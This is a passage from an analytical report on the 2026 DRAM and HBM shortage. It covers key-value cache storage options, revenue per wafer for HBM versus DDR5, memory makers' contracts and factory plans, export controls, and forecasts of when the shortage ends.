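These modules are too slow to replace HBM directly. Eight of them deliver about 1,200 GB per second, so reading the 164 GB cache from them for every token would limit the conversation to about seven tokens a second. They work better for storing a cache while its user is idle. The cache takes up about a third of the silicon it would need in HBM, and can move to the GPU when the user returns.

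In a test by Micron, which sells the memory modules, increasing memory from 1.5 TB to 2 TB made the first token of an answer arrive 2.3 times as fast with Llama 3 70B and 500,000 tokens. The effect was probably so large because 1.5 TB holds only nine caches of 164 GB, while 2 TB holds twelve. With twelve users and the smaller memory, the GPU would have to process three of the long texts again from the beginning. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of users.

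Other companies are having many servers share a pool of cheaper memory that doesn't need HBM's extra silicon. SK hynix demonstrated this for key-value caches in August, according to StorageReview's *SK hynix at FMS 2026* (2026). Futurum cites a throughput gain of up to 525% by researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese AI company, but that figure comes from a simulation. On real traffic, Moonshot's system handled 75% more requests.

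High-bandwidth flash stacks flash dies much as HBM stacks DRAM. SanDisk announced a first generation with 512 GB per stack and planned samples for the second half of 2026. One stack could hold Llama 3 70B's parameters three times over without using any DRAM wafers. But flash takes much longer than DRAM to start a read, and it wears out with repeated writing. It is therefore well suited to parameters, which rarely change, but poorly suited to a key-value cache, which grows with every token.

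SRAM is by far the fastest of these and needs by far the most silicon. Cerebras builds one processor from an entire wafer, with 44 GB of SRAM among its computing circuits. A wafer of HBM4 dies would hold about 1,700 GB before losses, almost 40 times as much. Storing Llama 3 70B at 16 bits takes at least four Cerebras wafers. TSMC, which is not a memory maker, produces these wafers, so choosing them leaves more DRAM for other customers, but it is a very expensive way to save DRAM when running large models with long conversations.

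### Whether savings would reduce demand

If compression halves the memory needed for each conversation, total demand falls only if AI companies keep less than twice as many tokens in memory. Similarly, the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. In his interview with Cutress, Praveen Vaidyanathan of Micron agreed that this "Jevons paradox" applied to AI. He said the falling cost of tokens was one reason usage, and with it demand for memory, had surged.

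Micron has an obvious interest in that argument, but some of the compression research supports it. In *Inference-Time Hyper-Scaling with KV Cache Compression*, Łańcucki and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained models to work with a cache one-eighth the usual size. They then used the freed memory to let the models reason longer, or along several lines at once, which improved their answers.

According to Samsung's slides, context windows, the longest texts models can take in, are growing about 30-fold a year. If actual use grew that fast, halving the cache would offset two and a half months of growth, and the 3.5-bit version would offset less than six months. Actual use almost certainly grows more slowly, because few conversations fill the window. Newer models also store less per token than Llama 3 does, so Samsung's figure greatly overstates how fast memory needs are rising.

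For PC and phone buyers, whether HBM is scarce matters more than the paradox. In August TrendForce expected HBM shipments to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. While HBM is scarce, any bits that one AI company saves will go to another, and memory makers will have no reason to move wafers back to DDR5.

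## September to December 2026: how makers divide their wafers and when new factories open

By late 2026, makers had a financial reason to move wafers back from HBM to DDR5. A wafer of ordinary memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, probably several times as much. Makers expanded HBM anyway, largely because they had promised it to customers.

### Revenue per wafer

If each HBM bit sells for P times as much as a DDR5 bit, and R is the trade ratio, then

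$$\frac{\text{revenue per HBM wafer}}{\text{revenue per DDR5 wafer}} = \frac{P}{R}$$

With the fivefold premium from before the shortage and a trade ratio of 3, an HBM wafer earns 1.67 times as much as a DDR5 wafer. If DDR5 prices then triple while yearly contracts hold HBM's price steady, the premium P falls to 1.67 and the HBM wafer earns only 0.56 times as much.

Actual prices moved further than that. In November, TrendForce told an audience in Seoul that HBM would rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). Ordinary DRAM has no single price, but applying TrendForce's quarterly increases to Naji's average of $3.01 per gigabyte for the third quarter of 2025 gives about $18 per gigabyte, or $2.25 per gigabit. Those increases include the 10 to 15% rise for the fourth quarter of 2026 in Evertiq's *AI keeps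 memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 imply an average of about $2.57 per gigabit for that year.

| | HBM ($ per gigabit) | Ordinary DRAM ($ per gigabit) | P | R | HBM revenue per wafer ÷ ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | | | 5.0 | 3 | 1.67 |
| End of 2026 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 0.74 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2027 | 3.70 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 3 | 0.48 |
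| 2027, higher trade ratio | 3.70 | 2.57 | 1.44 | 3.5 | 0.41 |

These ratios are rough, because the prices for ordinary DRAM are estimates and HBM's $1.67 is an average for the whole year. The conclusion that ordinary DRAM brings in more revenue per wafer is still fairly safe. To match it in 2027 at a trade ratio of 3, HBM would have to sell for about $7.70 per gigabit. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

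HBM also costs more to stack, test and package, and Micron's results of 30 September reflect this. The table shows operating margins, the share of revenue left after all running costs, from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The last column is calculated from these margins.

| Micron business unit | Margin a year earlier | Margin, fiscal fourth quarter 2026 | Revenue per dollar of cost |
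|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile and Client (phones and PCs) | 29% | 88% | $8.33 |
| Core Data Center | 25% | 85% | $6.67 |
| Automotive and Embedded | 20% | 79% | $4.76 |
| Cloud Memory (includes HBM) | 48% | 76% | $4.17 |

In one year, the unit that sells HBM went from the most profitable of the four to the least. It also sells other memory to large cloud companies, so its figures don't isolate HBM, but the formula predicts this change in ranking.

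### Why makers didn't switch

Mobile and Client, Micron's most profitable unit, was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter. A maker that looked only at that quarter's margins would have increased the unit's shipments.

The simplest explanation is that makers were bound by yearly HBM contracts, many signed before the shortage. A maker that broke one would risk its place in the next generation, because customers such as Nvidia test and approve each maker's HBM before buying it.

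A second reason, which applies to the industry as a whole, is that extra DDR5 would lower the price of all DDR5. TrendForce's split for the end of 2026 puts 22 of every 100 wafers in HBM. Suppose an HBM wafer earns a quarter as much as an ordinary one. If makers moved 10 of those 22 wafers to ordinary DRAM, the supply of ordinary DRAM would grow by 13%. A price drop of about 9% would cancel the whole gain in revenue, and small changes in supply have recently moved memory prices by far more than that. A single maker has a stronger incentive to switch, since its rivals would bear part of the loss from lower prices.

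### HBM contracts for 2027

The yearly negotiations gave makers a chance to catch up. In July, *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) described the surge in DDR5 prices as leverage for SK hynix to charge more for HBM4. Industry sources in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) said HBM prices could more than double, citing Nvidia's Rubin and HBM4's higher production costs among the reasons. By the end of September, TrendForce was forecasting a rise of 121%, according to *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토* (박, 2026). Part of that increase comes from customers moving to HBM4, which costs more than HBM3E.

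All three makers then reported that they had settled most or all of their 2027 sales. Micron said it had agreed "significant price increases" for the vast majority of its supply. Samsung said it had sold everything at its target prices and was still getting requests for more. SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, said the new terms would meaningfully narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and ordinary DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). A gap that narrows but remains fits the estimate above of a rise from 0.25 to 0.48.

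Only second-hand figures exist for what individual customers pay. After a trade show in August, the investment bank Cantor gave prices for SK hynix's HBM4 of $32 per gigabyte for Nvidia, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD, according to 박 (2026), in *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*. These equal $4, $4.50 and $5 per gigabit, within TrendForce's range. Earlier rumours had put Nvidia's price below $3.

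Buyers responded by asking for shorter stacks. An 8-layer HBM stack holds a third less data than a 12-layer stack but has the same number of data wires, so a GPU that uses it has less memory but the same bandwidth. The DRAM dies in 100 12-layer stacks are enough for 150 8-layer stacks. Cantor heard that Nvidia still had uses for more HBM but couldn't get enough, and wanted 8-layer stacks so that it could still ship about 15 million GPUs. TrendForce expects 8-layer HBM to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte, because the cost of each base die is spread over fewer DRAM dies.

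Removing layers, like adding them, makes almost no difference to wafers per bit. An 8-layer stack takes 4% more silicon per bit because its base die is spread over fewer layers, but at a 99% success rate per layer, its smaller stacking losses offset this.

### Record results, and more memory for servers

The table's Micron figures come from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), and its SK hynix figures come from Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026) and 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026). Samsung's revenue and profit come from 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (2026), and its price and shipment growth come from 凤凰网's *三星2027年HBM产能全售罄，预计2028年DRAM供应紧张* (2026). Micron's quarter ended about a month before the other two companies' quarters.

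| | Micron | SK hynix | Samsung (chip division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $54.2 billion | about $79 billion | about $111 billion |
| Margin | 87% gross | 80% operating | 72% operating |
| DRAM prices, change on the quarter | up high teens % | up high 20s % | up 20% |
| DRAM bits shipped, change on the quarter | up mid-single digits % | up about 10% | up single digits % |

Micron's revenue was nearly five times that of a year earlier, and most of the latest quarter's growth came from higher prices. The company forecast revenue of $61.5 billion for the next quarter, with a gross margin of about 86%.

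SK hynix's shipments best show where extra wafers went. Its server DDR5 shipments grew by more than 40% in a quarter when its total DRAM bits grew by about 10%. It plans to raise DDR5 output further by converting lines to its 1c node, while putting HBM4 into a new plant. A maker that is adding capacity can therefore expand both server DDR5 and HBM, and PCs and phones get what is left. TrendForce expects makers to keep their 2026 promises to PC companies but perhaps deliver less in 2027 (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

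*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said that DRAM supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. They may have meant supply to buyers without long-term contracts, but not total output, because Samsung forecast 15 to 20% more DRAM bits for the fourth quarter and SK hynix about 25% more.

Price increases did slow. If the fourth-quarter forecast holds, ordinary DRAM will end 2026 at 3.7 to 4.3 times its price in late 2025. For 2027, TrendForce forecast rises of 5 to 10% in the first quarter, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two, or 8 to 31% over the year. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives higher increases of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the last three quarters of 2026, but these come from press reports that TrendForce relayed, not from its own forecasts. Both series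 slow at a similar pace.

### Agreements that run for five years

In 2026 makers began to commit much of their ordinary memory for years ahead.

| | Long-term agreements | Amount covered |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 14 large customers, usually for five years | Over half of capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Samsung | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks | Target of 60 to 70% of capacity |
| Micron | 26 agreements | Over 35% of revenue through 2030 |

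SK hynix's agreements set a price range and require customers to pay deposits. Micron's are take-or-pay, so a customer owes the money even if it no longer wants the memory. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees the memory business leaving its old pattern of boom and bust, at least for now.

Such agreements make revenue per wafer less important in any one quarter, since the maker has already promised its output. They also limit how far prices can rise or fall. TrendForce found that prices for some server memory rose more slowly than the market in the fourth quarter because the agreements capped them.

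It is uncertain how well the contracts would hold in a slump. Micron's customers have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly as cash deposits. At the revenue Micron forecast for its next quarter, 35% of a year's sales would be about $86 billion, so the commitments cover less than five months of those sales. Beyond that, Micron would have to enforce contracts against customers whose next orders it also wanted.

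### New factories

Several plants are under way, but few will produce much before 2028. Micron has kept the dates it gave in December 2025 for its Idaho and New York plants.

| Maker | Site | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | M15X, Cheongju, South Korea | HBM4 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK hynix | First factory at Yongin, South Korea | Memory | Ramp-up planned for 2027 |
| Micron | First new Idaho factory | DRAM | First wafers mid-2027 |
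| Micron | Singapore | HBM packaging | Contributes in 2027 |
| Micron | Second new Idaho factory | DRAM | First wafers late 2028 |
| Micron | Japan | DRAM | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron | Singapore | Flash | Second half of 2028 |
| Micron | New York | DRAM | 2030 |

TrendForce reported that SK hynix is also preparing a packaging plant in Indiana. Samsung said in July that a new factory takes more than three years to start production and that it expected no large increase in supply before 2028, according to 董 in *三星电话会：存储供不应求“明年比今年更紧张*.

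HBM takes more than two quarters to go from wafer to finished package, so HBM from wafers started in Idaho in mid-2027 would reach customers in early 2028. Micron expects the industry's total DRAM bits to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, about the same as in 2026.

New factories will also add fewer bits if HBM needs more silicon. *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수* (권, 2026) quotes Samsung making this argument on 29 October. Samsung said that HBM4E and HBM5 dies will be larger than their predecessors and need many more metal layers, so the conversion ratio between HBM and conventional DRAM bits will rise.

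Samsung's statement publicly supports its competitor Micron's claim that the trade ratio is growing. Samsung designs its own dies and knows their sizes, so it isn't just repeating Micron. But it gave no number and spoke of future generations rather than HBM4. It was also explaining to investors why memory would stay scarce, as Micron usually is when it mentions the ratio.

TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of wafers by the end of 2027. If the ratio were 4 instead of 3, the same HBM bits would take 40%, and the supply of other DRAM would be 14% lower, a loss of more than half a year of the industry's normal growth.

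### Chinese supply and American export controls

China's CXMT is the main source of ordinary memory outside the three big makers. But it needs about 1.75 times as much silicon as SK hynix does on its 1b node to make the same amount of memory, judging by the density of CXMT's DDR5 die and assuming equal yields. American restrictions on chipmaking equipment make it harder for CXMT to close that gap.

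The US Commerce Department restricted exports of HBM itself to China in December 2024. Its rule set a limit of 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of the memory package. The stacks on AMD's 2015 Fury X reach about 3.7 and an HBM4 stack about 20, so the rule covers even first-generation HBM. A DDR5 die, at about 0.2, is far below the limit.

Chinese AI-chip companies therefore have a reason to want HBM from CXMT, which would have to make it on wafers it would otherwise use for ordinary memory. Export controls could thus reduce the supply of PC memory, depending on how many wafers CXMT commits to HBM.

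Controls on AI chips may have the opposite effect by reducing demand for memory. *삼성·SK, 내년 낸드값 하락 전망…D램 상승 폭도 줄어* (권, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 memory orders in late 2026, partly because they couldn't get enough GPUs. North American companies quickly bought the server DRAM that the Chinese firms gave up, but not all of the flash.

### Forecasts of the end

| Forecaster | Forecast |
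|---|---|
| SK hynix | Shortage lasts through 2030 |
| Samsung | Supply stays tight through 2028 |
| Micron | Tighter in 2027 and 2028, no end in sight |
| TrendForce | Contract prices level off in late 2027 and fall in 2028 |
| Counterpoint | Prices stabilise around mid-2027 |

The companies that sell memory expect the shortage to last longer than analysts do. They know their order books, but they also benefit if customers believe them and sign long-term agreements. The forecasts also predict slightly different things, since prices can stop rising during a shortage once buyers can't pay more.

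SK hynix said customers want more than twice the HBM it can supply. If demand were double the supply and then stopped growing, supply growing 22% a year would take three and a half years to catch up, until spring 2030. That happens to fit SK hynix's forecast. But customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, and that extra demand can disappear quickly. SK hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation.

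TrendForce became more cautious on 27 November. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that suppliers were reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 because they were worried about American policy on data centres, the flow of advanced chips between countries, and whether Nvidia would keep helping to finance neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power. In TrendForce's base case, contract prices for all DRAM products start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). 권's *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (2026) reports that Samsung executive Kim Yong-kwan had played down the worry about neoclouds on 18 November, putting them at only about 8% of the market.

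### Whether makers will overbuild

Memory makers have often ordered factories during a shortage and opened them during a slump. Much of the new capacity is due in 2028, when TrendForce expects prices to fall. Both Micron and SK hynix plan to spend more in 2027 than they had previously planned or spent. In response to concerns about oversupply, SK hynix said that more factories don't mean more supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and each new node adds fewer bits than earlier ones did.

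The outlook for flash memory prices reversed in less than two months. At the start of October, TrendForce forecast that flash contract prices would rise 15 to 20% in the fourth quarter. By late November it had cut that to 8 to 13% and expected prices to fall from early 2027, with supply growing 25 to 30% over the year. China's YMTC had become the third-largest flash maker by shipments, with a 14% share. DRAM prices may not follow, because DRAM has fewer suppliers and HBM competes for its wafers.

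Demand for DRAM also depends on whether a few cloud companies can pay for it. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecast in August that these companies' capital spending would grow 50% in 2027 and that memory's share of it would rise from 47% to 68%. For every $100 they spend in 2026, spending on memory would rise from $47 to $102 in 2027, while spending on everything else would fall from $53 to $48. They would have to cut what they spend on processors, buildings and power to pay for the memory, which seems hard to sustain. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, which is still 69% above 2026.

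A fall in HBM orders would worsen a glut by more than the lost orders alone, because makers could use many of the freed wafers for ordinary DRAM. Suppose HBM takes 30 of every 100 wafers at the end of 2027, and AI companies cancel a third of their orders. That would free 10 wafers, enough to raise the supply of other DRAM by 14%. The higher the trade ratio, the more DDR5 makers could produce for each cancelled gigabyte of HBM.
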